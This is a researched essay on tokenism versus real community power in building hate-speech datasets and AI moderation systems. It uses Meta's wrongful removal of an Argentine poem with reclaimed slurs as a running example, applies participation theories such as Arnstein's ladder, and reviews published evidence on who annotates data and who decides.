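# Tokenism and Community Participation in AI Datasets and Decisions about Harmful Content

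## How labelled examples become decisions about harmful content

Social media platforms use artificial intelligence (AI) to find hate speech and other harmful content in users' posts. Most of these systems learned from labelled examples. People read thousands of posts and marked each one as hateful or harmless, and a computer model learned the pattern. The groups that hate speech targets have a stake in those examples, and researchers now often invite their members to supply or label them. These people seldom get to decide what counts as hateful or what happens to a post once the system flags it. Critics call this tokenism, meaning that a project visibly includes people but gives them little or no power over the outcome.

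Content moderation means deciding whether to remove, hide, label or leave up a piece of online content. Annotation means attaching labels such as "hateful" or "not hateful" to examples used to train or test a model, and the people who do this, paid or unpaid, are annotators. Several annotators often label the same post, and aggregation combines their answers into a single label. A minoritized community is a group that is in a weaker position because of social arrangements, whatever its size, so women can be one even where they outnumber men. A decision right is the recognized authority to settle a given question. If a platform asks gay users about its list of banned slurs but then decides itself what goes on the list, it has consulted them but kept the decision right.

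Moderation errors are either wrongful removals (false positives), which take down content that breaks no rule, or missed harms (false negatives), which leave up content that breaks one. Minoritized communities can suffer from both at the same time, when abuse aimed at them stays up and their own harmless speech is removed.

### One line of a poem

In January 2025 an Instagram user in Argentina posted a poem as a carousel of eight text-only images. President Javier Milei had just criticized the "LGBT agenda" in a speech, and the poem urged readers to protest. The second image suggested that readers might feel unaffected by events because they were not a "puto, trava, woman, retiree or a student". The first two words are slurs for gay men and trans women, but LGBTQIA+ people in Argentina also use them for themselves without hostile meaning, a practice known as reclaiming language.

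According to the Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*, nobody reported the post, but a day later automated systems at Meta, Instagram's owner, flagged the second image and sent it to a human moderator, who judged that it broke the rules. Meta removed the image and put a strike on the user's account. After a second reviewer rejected the user's appeal, the user appealed to the Oversight Board, which can overturn Meta's content decisions. When the Board took up the case, Meta restored the image. The Board agreed that the removal had been wrong, although it thought the poem touched on several of Meta's exceptions for slurs without fitting neatly into any of them.

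### From the first decision to a set of labels

A detector built in the usual way could produce the same result through a series of choices that people make without targeting the poet. Other people could make any of those choices instead.

| Step | Who usually decides | What a community could decide instead |
|---|---|---|
| Building a detector | A platform or a research team | Whether to have one, and for which problem |
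| Defining harm | Platform policy staff or researchers | Which words and acts count, and which uses are exempt |
| Collecting posts | Dataset builders | Which posts go in, with how much context, and whether builders may use members' own posts |
| Writing instructions | Dataset builders | What annotators must ask about a slur before they label it |
| Recruiting annotators | Dataset builders | Who is competent to judge which posts |
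| Combining labels | Dataset builders | Whether the majority wins, members' labels count for more, or disagreement stays in the data |
| Training or prompting a model | Engineers | Which tests the model must pass before anyone uses it |
| Setting a threshold | The platform | How many wrongful removals to accept for each harm caught |
| Attaching an action | The platform | Removal, a warning, review by a member, or nothing |

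*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets in 36 languages. The most common goal, shared by 39 of the datasets, was to support automation or the development of models. A team that starts with that goal has already decided that software should judge this speech, and a community might have had views on that decision.

The next step is to define harm. Of the 135 datasets, 71 used an earlier definition, 41 used a new one and 23 had no reported definition. Platforms use internal policies. According to Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022), the company's regional teams collect at least 50 pieces of content containing a candidate word and study how people use it. Policy teams then assess the evidence against Meta's rules. Meta asks civil society groups for input on what should count as a slur, but its own staff decide. Both words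 in the poem were on Meta's slur list.

An entry on a list of slurs can do damage long after someone adds it. In January 2024, Meta listed the Kenyan word "tugeges" as an ethnic insult against Kikuyu people. About a year later, its software removed a comment that used the word to mock a politician's supporters. The Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* reports that many Kenyans had come to use the term for blind political loyalty, whatever the voter's ethnicity. Meta removed the word from the list only after the Board asked about it, and restored the comment about five months after it was posted. Definitions built around slurs also miss some harmful content. Wang and colleagues point out that antisemitic conspiracy theories often rely on coded language rather than explicit slurs.

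The way posts are collected narrows the data further. Builders of 73 of the datasets searched for keywords or hashtags, and 26 datasets drew on pages or accounts likely to attract hate. If a search for "puto" returns mostly insults, nearly every post containing the word will be labelled hateful, and a model trained on those posts is likely to classify a poem that uses it differently as another insult. Annotators also tend to see only the text of a post. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 annotators from LGBTQIA+, Black and women's communities whether a moderation model should report posts containing slurs as hate speech, supposing first that the author belonged to the group and then that the author did not. Their answers changed depending on the author's supposed identity, and for two of the three slurs studied they were generally more lenient towards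 an author from the group. A model cannot learn that difference from a dataset with no information about authors.

Annotation instructions can be descriptive, inviting annotators to give their own judgment, or prescriptive, telling them to apply a fixed rule. *HateDay* (2024), a dataset meant to represent one day on Twitter, used 36 annotators, three per language or country, and had them keep strictly to written guidelines. This approach makes sense when the aim is to enforce one policy consistently, but it means that whoever writes the guidelines makes the important decision before any annotator starts work. If the guidelines list "puto" as a slur, with no exception, a gay annotator from Buenos Aires has to mark a poem that uses the word as hateful, even if he reads it as solidarity.

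It is often impossible to check who the annotators are. More than half of the datasets in the survey (78) had no information on annotator demographics, and only six reported sexual orientation. Recruiting annotators from the targeted group helps, but they will not all agree. Among the annotators Chance and colleagues recruited, agreement on every question was 0.33 or lower, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The study was small and recruited through networks for AI researchers, so its results cannot be taken to represent these communities as a whole. Still, the disagreement it found makes it hard to treat any one member as speaking for a group.

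The next step usually removes disagreement among annotators. Builders of 48 datasets took a majority vote, and nine threw out the posts on which annotators disagreed. Suppose three people with descriptive instructions label the second image of the poem. Two know the words only as insults and choose "hateful"; the third uses them among friends and chooses "not hateful". Under a majority vote, the dataset records "hateful". Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) warn in *CrowdWorkSheets* that such aggregation can exclude the perspectives of minority annotators, and they suggest keeping the disagreement in the data as a signal. In *HateDay* all three annotators agreed on 93.4 per cent of tweets, but voting affects only the remaining tweets, and reclaimed slurs are likely to be among them.

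### From labels to a removal

During training, software adjusts the model's internal parameters until its output matches the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the model never receives the policy behind those labels. It has to infer the rule from what the "unsafe" examples have in common. An exception for reclaimed language therefore has almost no effect if it is written in the policy but hardly appears in the labelled examples.

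The finished model usually returns a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the score at which the platform acts. Suppose the model gives the poem's second image 0.80, because of the two slurs, and a real threat against a trans woman 0.75, because it contains no slur. A threshold of 0.70 catches the threat but wrongly removes the poem, while 0.85 leaves the poem up but misses the threat. A threshold between the two scores, such as 0.78, gets both wrong. No threshold gets both right, because the model learned from the labels to rank the two posts in the wrong order. Even when the ranking is sound, raising the threshold means removing fewer harmless posts but missing more harmful ones, and the people affected by these errors rarely choose the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, one of two hate speech classifiers flagged almost a third of the examples in *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset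 of queer slang in which every example was harmless.

Whoever runs a platform decides separately what happens to content above the threshold. Administrators of forums that run on the discussion software Discourse can have a toxicity model flag a post, or have the software ask the writer to reconsider before posting. Meta can set its system to remove content, as it did in Kenya, or to queue it for a person to review, as it did with the poem.

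Human review did not keep the poem online. The reviewer saw only one of its eight images, and Meta does not ask front-line reviewers to infer what a user meant. Under its guidance on slur lists, reviewers should lean towards treating content as a violation when context is lacking and no other permitted use applies, so the missing context counted against the poet. Speaking the language is not always enough either. In the case behind the Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), a post meant to reclaim insults for effeminate men went through five reviews by fluent Arabic speakers, three of whom found that it broke the rules. The Board told Meta to seek regular input from the minorities these slurs target.

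The same error has kept happening. In 2025, a Brazilian user lost an image from a tribute to older lesbian couples even though the slur appeared only in other images of the carousel, according to the Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships*. The Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five more wrongful removals, from Greece, Germany, Ecuador, India and the United States. Because the Board picks its cases, they show how the error happens but not how often. Error rates have to come from other studies.

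### When a language model reads the rules

Large language models, general-purpose systems that learn from vast amounts of text, can apply a platform's policy without anyone first labelling a training set. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes how a platform can write its policy as a prompt, a set of plain-language instructions, and give it to the model together with the post. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta had begun testing moderation tools built on such models. Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer trained on labelled examples, goes out of service after 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

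Prompting is attractive to communities because it makes rules easier to change. Under the older method, adding an exception for reclaimed slurs might mean relabelling old data, which Palla and colleagues say is often impractical. With a prompt, someone can add a sentence and test it the same day. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a freely downloadable model, takes a written policy and a piece of content and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A volunteer-run forum with enough computing power could use it to apply its own rules.

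In OpenAI's description, the developer still has to write the policy and decide what to do with the model's verdicts. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company's own experts remain in charge of writing policies and of designing, training and evaluating the AI system. Human labels are also used in testing, because the usual way to check whether a model applies a policy correctly is to compare its verdicts with people's. OpenAI scored its model against a "golden set" of labels, and whoever supplies such a set decides what a correct answer is. The company also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the new model.

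The poem raises the same difficulties in this shorter chain. Meta's policy allows slurs used in an empowering sense when the user's intent is clear, but a model given that policy must still interpret "clear". If the software passes the model only the second image, the model has no more information than the human reviewer had.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, doubt that writing the prompt gives a community control. Models prioritise instructions from the company that built them over those from users, so a community's rule ranks below instructions that the community does not control. The researchers also expect volunteer moderators to lose skill once they stop applying the rules themselves, and communities to start wording their norms to suit the model. The paper reports no experiment that tests these predictions. The point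 about ranked instructions is harder to dismiss, since it describes how the systems work today.

### Shaping the data and making the decision

People can shape the data without having any say in the decision. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of test cases for hate speech detectors, includes sentences with reclaimed slurs, and its makers asked members of the relevant groups whether the sentences were realistic. Those members improved the test but gained no power over any platform, whether or not it uses the test. Conversely, a forum run by trans people could take a model that strangers trained, write its own policy, and decide what happens to each flagged post.

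Who shapes the data and who makes the decision are separate questions, and evidence on one does not settle the other. If an experiment showed that gay annotators recognize reclaimed slurs better than other people do, that would be a good reason to recruit them, but it would leave open whether gay users should control what a platform removes. Disagreement within a community makes it harder to say who may decide on everyone's behalf, but it is no reason to exclude members' labels from the data.

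## What theories say separates participation from tokenism

Much of the research on tokenism in AI draws on Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), an article on American city planning. Arnstein had advised the US housing department on Model Cities, a federal programme for run-down neighbourhoods that promised residents access to decisions. She defined participation as power, and argued that people without it participate only when they gain a share in setting goals, policies and budgets. She did not think that coming to a meeting or filling in a questionnaire was enough.

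### A ladder with eight rungs

Arnstein ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. The last column of the table adds invented examples from content moderation.

| Rung | Group | What officials and residents do | Counterpart in content moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Nonparticipation | Officials put residents on rubber-stamp committees to win their support | A company names an advisory group in a press release but never shows it the rules |
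| 2. Therapy | Nonparticipation | Officials treat powerlessness as a fault in the residents and try to cure it | Users who report abuse get a course on coping with it |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Officials tell residents about a plan, often late, and take no replies | A company publishes its slur list once it is in force |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Officials collect opinions through surveys, meetings and hearings | A company surveys gay users about the list and promises nothing |
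| 5. Placation | Tokenism | A few residents join a board, but officials keep the final say | Two gay users join a policy board of fifteen |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Both sides negotiate rules that neither can change alone | A company and a community organization must agree on each definition |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Residents hold most of the seats, or a veto | Community representatives hold most seats on the board that defines harm |
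| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Residents run the programme | A community organization builds the dataset and decides who may use it |

Informing, consultation and placation count as tokenism because people can hear and speak, but those in charge keep the right to decide. For example, residents of a half-black, half-white neighbourhood in Providence, Rhode Island, noticed that officials had planned four small playgrounds for the white part and two for the black part. An official replied with a long technical explanation that most of the residents did not understand, and the residents endorsed the plan.

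Consultation can fail even when people speak freely, because officials choose the questions. Surveys paid for with anti-poverty money repeatedly found that poor mothers wanted playgrounds, but most had answered without knowing their options. Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free health insurance was possible. A survey that asks gay users which words to ban has the same flaw if some of them would prefer no automatic removal.

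Placation gives a few residents a seat, but it is still tokenism if they aren't accountable to the neighbourhood and the old elite can outvote them. Residents can have more power than this even with a minority of seats. In Philadelphia, they won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee after threatening to protest against the city's application for Model Cities money. Their organization had the neighbourhood's support and received more than $20,000 a month, which paid for its own planners and organizers. The city could not send a plan to its council until the two sides had settled their differences, which gave the residents a veto. Arnstein classed this arrangement as partnership.

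She saw some value in the lower rungs. In Denver, planners assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shops gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and they and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions in the neighbourhood instead. Consultation changed the plan, but nothing in her account suggests that the planners had to listen.

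Arnstein also admitted that the ladder was a simplification. Real programmes might need 150 rungs, and neither residents nor officials are a uniform group. Officials can hire residents on any rung, whether to use their skills, to placate them or to discredit them with their neighbours. Likewise, a project that hires gay people as annotators to label slurs could be almost anywhere on the ladder, depending on what else they are allowed to decide.

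Researchers who apply the ladder to AI mostly place projects on its middle rungs. *Position* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025), which argues for a public "right to AI", places traditional AI practice at informing or consultation at best. *The urban right to AI* (2026) puts user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports there too, unless they come with enforceable rights of influence. In *Power and Public Participation in AI*, Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023) warn that AI has outpaced the public participation society needs to decide how to use it. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) reviewed participatory projects and found numerous papers whose researchers tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them, which comes close to therapy, the second rung.

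### Annotation as work

The residents in these stories knew they were taking part in something, but many people contribute to AI without knowing it. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) therefore counts some participation simply as work. Its examples include photographers whose pictures end up in training data, crowdworkers who label those pictures, and web users who sort images to prove that they are human. These people keep AI systems going, often without consent, acknowledgement or pay. The paper also describes participation as consultation, in which designers run short projects to ask various groups for their views, and participation as justice, in which designers and a community form a long-term partnership that benefits both.

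A paid annotator who applies fixed instructions to posts is doing a job. Sloane and colleagues argue that people who do such work should be able to give or refuse consent and should be paid fairly, and that content moderators also need proper support. Even if a company does all this, the annotator's community still has no say in what counts as hate. If the company then advertises the dataset as "built with the community", it is participation-washing, or using the appearance of participation to legitimize decisions made elsewhere. Sloane and colleagues describe the same practice in other fields, such as international development, where powerful agencies manufactured the consent of local communities.

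They also doubt that companies can achieve participation as justice. Technology firms profit from scale because they can sell a product made for one place in many others at little extra cost. A partnership with a community takes continuing effort and can't be extended to other places in the same way. A list of exemptions for slurs written with trans women in Buenos Aires may be useless in Madrid, and a platform that wanted such a list for every country would have to pay for the work each time. Because this argument is about incentives, it doesn't rule out success by a company that is willing to pay.

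Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, classify projects by their aims. Some organizers want a better dataset or model and give participants fixed tasks, such as labelling. Others want to improve a product's design and ask for feedback within limits they have set. In a third type, called collective exploration, the agenda is based on a community's needs, and its members may drop the project. Birhane and colleagues say this is rare in AI, where researchers prize efficiency and measurable performance.

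A project's aim limits the questions participants can raise. An annotator hired to improve accuracy may do so and still have no way to object to the system's purpose. Birhane and colleagues point out that more accurate computer vision does not help refugees if someone uses it to target them. Similarly, labels that teach a model to understand queer slang could help a platform protect queer users, but they could also help a hostile government find them.

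Communities that run their own projects risk co-optation, in which a more powerful organization takes over the results or the legitimacy of their work. Birhane and colleagues worry that companies could profit from language data that African volunteers collected and shared under their own rules, and could become the recognized authorities on those languages. They cite the historical example of British colonial rule in Africa in the 1920s, which worked through local chiefs and so appeared participatory.

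### Four questions and four modes

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) compares nine traditions of participation, including workplace design, deliberative democracy and the mathematics of voting. The comparison produced a grid of four questions by four modes.

*Why is participation needed?* Organizers may want a better outcome, which could mean a product that suits its users or one that earns the company more money or legitimacy. They may also believe people have a right to a say in what affects them.

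*What is on the table?* refers to the decisions participants can influence or make. If experts draw up five policies and ask people to rank them, someone who wants a sixth has no way to propose it. In other traditions, participants help decide what the project is about.

*Who is involved?* Organizers may choose participants themselves, draw them at random, or work with representatives. They may include only direct users or everyone the system affects. *Going public* (2023), on participation in commercial AI labs, raises the problem of what "the public" means when a product affects several publics in several regions. According to Birhane and colleagues, invitations usually miss the worst-off people, including those with little free time, low literacy or no connections.

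Participation can take different forms. A poll records what people think now, a discussion lets them learn and change their minds, and a workshop lets them make something together.

The modes describe how much power people have. Organizers *consult* participants by asking for their preferences, and *include* them by having them discuss options that someone else has defined. Participants *collaborate* when they help create the options, and *own* a process when they shape its procedures and decide its outcome. A project can be in a different mode on each question.

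Suppose a company wants 10,000 labelled posts to train a detector of anti-gay and anti-trans abuse in Argentine Spanish. In the tokenistic version, it hires 30 LGBTQIA+ annotators through a crowdwork site and sends them its existing policy on slurs. In the meaningful version, it signs an agreement with a federation of local LGBTQIA+ groups before anyone collects any posts. The scores for this example are illustrative.

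| Question | Token version | Mode | Meaningful version | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why? | The company wants a more accurate model and a good press release | Consult | The federation and the company agree on two goals: less abuse and fewer wrongful removals | Collaborate |
| What is on the table? | Whether each post fits the company's definition | Consult | The federation decides the definition, the exemptions, whether to continue after a trial, and who may use the data | Own |
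| Who? | The company picks individual annotators | Consult | Member groups elect representatives, with seats reserved for trans people, and the representatives choose the annotators | Own |
| In what form? | Annotators complete one online task | Consult | Representatives and company staff draft the guidelines at paid meetings, and other members label posts if they wish | Collaborate |

In the token version, the policy lists both reclaimed slurs from the Instagram poem without an exception, so the annotators mark the line as hateful. One of them comments that gay men use the word for themselves, but nobody at the company has to read the comment. In the meaningful version, the representatives notice during a trial on 200 posts that the draft guidelines condemn this kind of speech. They add an exemption and have the trial posts labelled again, and the company cannot use the dataset until the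 representatives approve it.

The same 30 people could do the labelling in both versions. The two datasets could even contain the same labels, if the company's staff happened to write a good policy. The grid measures power over the result, so a project can score well on it and still produce poor data. Even the meaningful version covers only the dataset. Unless the agreement goes further, the company still chooses the threshold and decides what happens to a flagged post.

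### Tests that an outsider could apply

Based on these theories, a journalist, a regulator or a potential participant could check several things. One is a record of decisions that participants made against the organizer's wishes, since inventing such a record is harder than calling a survey "collaboration".

An outsider can start with the definition of harm, by comparing the guidelines from before and after participants saw them. Identical texts do not prove tokenism, since the participants may have liked the first draft, so the outsider also needs to find out who would have settled a disagreement. Meta's slur lists fail this test because the company's own staff have the last word.

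Participants should also be able to stop the project. Data & Society (2023), a research institute, includes decision-making power in its definition of public participation in AI. Birhane and colleagues list 17 questions for project teams to ask themselves, including how participants can question whether a tool should exist at all. Evidence that participants can stop a project would be a written right to end the work, granted while ending it is still realistic. This test is demanding, since none of the 80 published projects that Delgado and colleagues examined let participants rule out AI.

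Another check is whether participants can see what their input changed. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that participation needs clear targets, meaning particular models, standards, regulations or deployments that public input could change. In the Argentine example, the company could publish each of the federation's requests, along with the resulting decision and the reason for it. A general statement that the company "listened to the community" would not show what the federation's input changed.

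Control over later use is the easiest to forget because it matters only after the participants have finished their work. Díaz and colleagues want dataset builders to record whether they will track or limit how others use the data, whether they told annotators about its release, and whether annotators can withdraw their contributions later. Withdrawal alone is weak protection, because deleting the original data changes little once other people have copied it or trained models on it. A community that cares about later use therefore needs a say before release.

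Two further tests concern the participants themselves. Arnstein's account of placation suggests asking who chose the representatives and whether the community can replace them. Birhane and colleagues ask whether people could refuse or leave without harm to themselves or their communities. For example, an annotator who loses a week's pay for refusing to read more abusive content cannot refuse without harm.

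### Whether more control is always better

Delgado and colleagues say that handing ownership to participants, the highest level of their grid, is not necessarily the right goal for every project. They want organizers to state in advance how much authority participants will have.

Arnstein listed several long-standing objections to full community control. Critics said that it encouraged separatism, broke up public services, cost more and let opportunists within minority groups take advantage. Residents might also win control without enough money to succeed. She took these objections seriously, but answered that advocates of community control had seen every other remedy fail. The objection about money also applies to content moderation. If a platform gave a small volunteer group full responsibility for anti-trans abuse but no budget, the group would take on the most distressing part of the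 platform's work and the blame for any mistakes.

Community control can also mean control by a few members. A 1968 study by the US housing department found that most cities in the Model Cities programme were not working with representative neighbourhood groups. The residents who took part came mainly from the upwardly mobile working class, and their agreement was a poor guide to the views of the young, the unemployed and the very poor. A federation run by gay men in the capital might similarly overlook trans women elsewhere in the country. Reserved seats and elections help, but someone still has to decide which subgroups get a seat.

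Some decisions also belong to the wider public. Birhane and colleagues argue that participation organized by private bodies cannot replace democratic politics, especially where the law uses coercion. A community may be the best judge of whether a word is an insult, but it has a weaker claim to decide alone whether the person who wrote it committed a crime, because that person also has rights.

Many people would rather have a small role. Some Model Cities residents attended three to five meetings a week, which few people with jobs and children could keep up. Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. One said that full participation would leave participants without "a life to live", and another recommended lighter methods, such as surveys, for people who did not want more workshops.

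A small role can still be meaningful participation if people choose it knowingly. Ajmani and colleagues propose a ladder of three rungs for people who influence AI systems without a direct contract with one. *Informedness* means having enough information to decide whether to take part. *Consent* means being able to agree or refuse without coercion, and *agency* means being able to shape one's participation and its results. Each rung depends on the one below, so agreement without information does not count as consent.

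Two of their 12 interviewees show how the freedom to refuse work depends on information. One, a mental health expert, was glad to label therapy sessions for a company whose product she believed in, and could swap out any session that was too upsetting. The other labelled photographs of border crossings on a crowdwork site, and stopped when she realised that someone might use her work for a purpose she opposed. She had been free to refuse from the beginning, but had not known how her work might be used.

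The order of the rungs is less certain. In Philadelphia, information came after power: residents won power by threatening a protest, then used the city's money to hire experts who could explain its plans to them. The three rungs also describe individuals, while a community can act through representatives. If the federation in Argentina controls the definition of abuse, a member who labels ten posts a year and skips the meetings still belongs to a group with real power, as long as members can vote the representatives out.

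Some practitioners defend limited participation by arguing that the alternative is none. One interviewee admitted to Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but called this "better than nothing". Delgado and colleagues reply that such participation can be worse than nothing if it exploits people, strengthens those who already have power, or replaces something more meaningful.

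Which side is right depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a company would have spoken to nobody, a two-hour session that uncovers a missing exemption for reclaimed slurs is a gain. If local groups were already pressing the company for a formal agreement, the same session could do harm by letting the company say it had consulted them. Delgado and colleagues do not measure how often either happens. A company can avoid much of the problem by describing its work accurately. For example, "We paid 30 gay annotators to apply our policy" makes clear that the annotators did not write the policy.

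### Making participation checkable

Díaz and colleagues designed CrowdWorkSheets, a documentation tool, partly to help builders accurately describe datasets labelled by crowdworkers. It covers five stages, from wording the task to releasing the dataset. Builders record, among other things, the exact instructions, the annotators' pay, any channel for feedback, the patterns of disagreement, and how individual answers became final labels.

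Díaz and colleagues illustrate their form with an imaginary dataset of 20,000 tweets labelled for toxicity. The builders favour annotators who have experienced online harassment, guarantee them a living wage, warn them about the content and tell them that disagreement is expected. They also choose the definition of toxicity themselves, and reject annotators who do not apply it to several tweets the builders consider clearly toxic. This considerate and well-documented project would still count mostly as consultation on Delgado and colleagues' grid. A reader could see that from the completed form, but the form does not require builders to state whether annotators could reject the definition or end the project.

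*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "participation ledger", a digital record that links people's contributions to what changed afterwards. For each contribution, the organizers enter how they recruited the contributor, what the contributor consented to, how much they paid them and how others may reuse the material. Developers who change the system must name the contributions that prompted the change and attach a test that anyone with access can repeat on later versions.

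In the Argentine case, the first entry might be a complaint that the detector flags words gay men use to describe themselves. The developers would add an exemption, link it to the complaint and attach 50 harmless sentences that the detector must not flag. If a new version flags those sentences six months later, the federation can issue what Mushkani calls a capability voucher, a formal request to pause or restrict one function, such as the automatic removal of posts containing those words. Because their test caught the fault, the people who wrote the sentences could also earn credits, which the company might convert into pay.

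Mushkani compared these requirements with the public documents of four AI projects in urban planning. Only one gave clear terms for paying participants, and none fully documented which contributions led to which changes. The projects may have done more than they wrote down. Mushkani also confirmed that sample entries fit the proposed format, but did not report any use of the ledger in a working system, so its effect on anyone's power is unknown.

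The design has limits that a trial would not remove. The ledger records what developers say they changed in response to a contribution, so they could claim that a community's complaint led to a change they had already planned. A voucher has force only if an organization has agreed to honour it, in a contract or in its own release process. A detailed record of who complained about what could also endanger people where being openly gay is dangerous. Mushkani allows for pseudonyms and restricted access, but concedes that the need for an audit trail can conflict with people's safety and right to withdraw.

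Mushkani also warns of performative compliance, where organizations focus on "filling fields rather than shifting power". A company could complete every entry for the token dataset described above, including the recruitment method, consent form and hourly rate, and still make every decision itself. Mushkani therefore calls for independent oversight, with reviewers who judge the quality of participation as well as the completeness of the record.

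## What reviews of published projects found

Several research teams have reviewed published AI projects and counted which decisions participants could influence. Their counts depend on what project teams reported, so a project that shared power without reporting it would score badly.

### Which decisions participants could influence

Delgado and colleagues applied their grid of four questions and four modes to 80 research papers from a large library of computing research and the proceedings of leading AI conferences. Each paper had to describe the design of an AI system and report using participatory methods. They excluded papers that only called for participation or criticized it. The systems included classifiers, recommendation tools and robots, with uses ranging from healthcare to content moderation. Two of the researchers coded the papers and settled disagreements by discussion.

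| What participants could do | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Shape the user interface | 80 |
| Give their preferences or values, for example in a survey, interview or role-play | 68 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Influence the model | 8 |
| Stay involved throughout | 3 |
| Rule out AI as a solution | 0 |

Of the 68 projects that collected preferences, 57 heard from people only once. A project on social robots was one of the exceptions. Its team interviewed participants, developed ideas with them and then took the final designs back to the community.

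Shaping the interface could mean helping to design how a system explains its output. On a social media platform, that would be like asking users how to word a removal notice but not what should be removed. Influence over the model covered the type of model, the information it used, its training goal and the threshold for a decision. These choices affect which posts a hate speech detector flags, and only one project in ten let participants influence any of them.

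Project leads chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects, often by asking whoever was at hand or willing. Only six teams built relationships with community groups and let those relationships guide the choice. No team talked with participants early on about what their role should be.

The zero in the last row is partly due to how the researchers chose their sample. They looked for papers about designing AI systems, and a project whose participants rejected AI would probably not have produced such a paper. The other figures may overstate how much influence people have in AI projects generally, because every paper in the sample reported using participatory methods. Ordinary AI projects probably gave the people they affected even less influence.

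### Why ambitions shrank

Delgado and colleagues also invited 23 of the papers' authors to an interview, and 12 accepted. Seven worked in academia, three in industry, one at a non-profit and one in the public sector. Many had wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time, the money or their organization's support. Often the organization had already decided to use AI, and participants could discuss only how to use it.

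One interviewee said that goals and performance indicators came from the top of the organization, and that standing up for participants meant having to "fight more with management". Another doubted that companies would change a product's direction because participants wanted them to. Even a company that liked the idea of participation could insist on including people who mattered to the business, and one team had to include its sponsors.

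Academics had different problems. Building trust with a community takes years, but universities reward quick publication and many student projects last one semester. One researcher started a multi-year project hoping to find outside funding later, and might have to abandon participants halfway if the money never comes. Another admitted that the team had started with people who were easy to contact and left out those the project was meant to benefit.

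Teams under this kind of pressure often used substitutes for the people affected. In one education project, teachers played the part of children. An industry researcher asked colleagues to speak for users with similar backgrounds. Some teams put user experience specialists between engineers and participants, and one researcher on the algorithmic side of a project "hardly got to talk to them at all". Other teams trained a model on participants' preferences and used it to vote on their behalf. In a project on allocating resources, many participants changed their priorities while answering the questions, so the team struggled to build a model that represented them.

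A platform could take the same shortcuts with slurs. For example, a gay employee in California might approve a rule on the word "puto" for users in Buenos Aires. A model of users' preferences could also go out of date, because words change meaning, as "tugeges" did in Kenya.

Delgado and colleagues did not accept everything the interviewees said to explain their own compromises. They called the warning that full participation would leave people without "a life to live" a straw man that seemed to justify doing less.

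### Annotators whom the builders do not know

People who commission labels describe similar pressures. *Annotator Diversity in Data Practices* (Kapania and Taylor, 2023) draws on 16 interviews and a survey of 44 AI practitioners, and reports that they had thoughtful views on annotator diversity but rarely planned for it. *A hunt for the Snark*, by their co-author Ding Wang (2023), adds that most survey respondents thought diversity affected the quality of a dataset, yet few considered it when recruiting. Practitioners often selected annotators by language or location and seldom asked about relevant experience. For the Argentine poem, that would mean hiring Spanish speakers, perhaps in Argentina, without knowing whether any of them had ever used "trava" for themselves.

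Some practitioners believed that their tasks had definite right answers, so it did not matter who gave them. They saw differences between annotators as bias and tried to remove them with training and explicit instructions. This makes sense for a task such as marking the verbs in a sentence, but it works less well for judging reclaimed slurs.

Other practitioners wanted a more diverse group of annotators but did not know who their annotators were. Outside companies did the hiring, and legal and privacy concerns limited what practitioners could ask. Deadlines also discouraged contact with annotators. When labels conflicted, practitioners often resolved the conflict themselves without asking the annotators what they had meant.

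The study was small and covered many kinds of AI, so it can't show how common these habits are among builders of hate speech datasets. Its questions were also about diversity, which is different from power.

More recent work suggests that information is still lacking. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025 in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. The researchers used a language model to extract details of the 2,667 annotation tasks in those papers. Reporting improved over the period. Papers often gave the recruitment method and the number of items labelled, but many left out annotators' training, pay, language skills or demographics. The model matched a human-checked answer key about as well as human coders matched each other. That agreement was only moderate, roughly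 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single entry.

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed annotation research published in seven venues between 2020 and 2025. They argue that the usual idea of "ground truth", a single correct label for each example, treats human disagreement as technical noise. Two members of their team also worked on the study of annotator diversity, so the two works are not fully independent.

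### Hate speech research and its intended beneficiaries

Wong (2024), in *What is the social benefit of hate speech detection research?*, used public documents to rate the training data of 48 hate speech detection systems published between 2016 and 2020 against eight ethical principles. Evidence of accountability could include participatory design or approval from an ethics board. Wong found no evidence of accountability for 46 of the 48 systems, and none fully met the principle. By contrast, 39 fully met the principle of reliability, which includes publishing data and test results.

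These are one researcher's judgments, and some teams may have consulted people without saying so. Still, the difference between the two scores suggests that the teams documented their systems' performance far more carefully than any human oversight.

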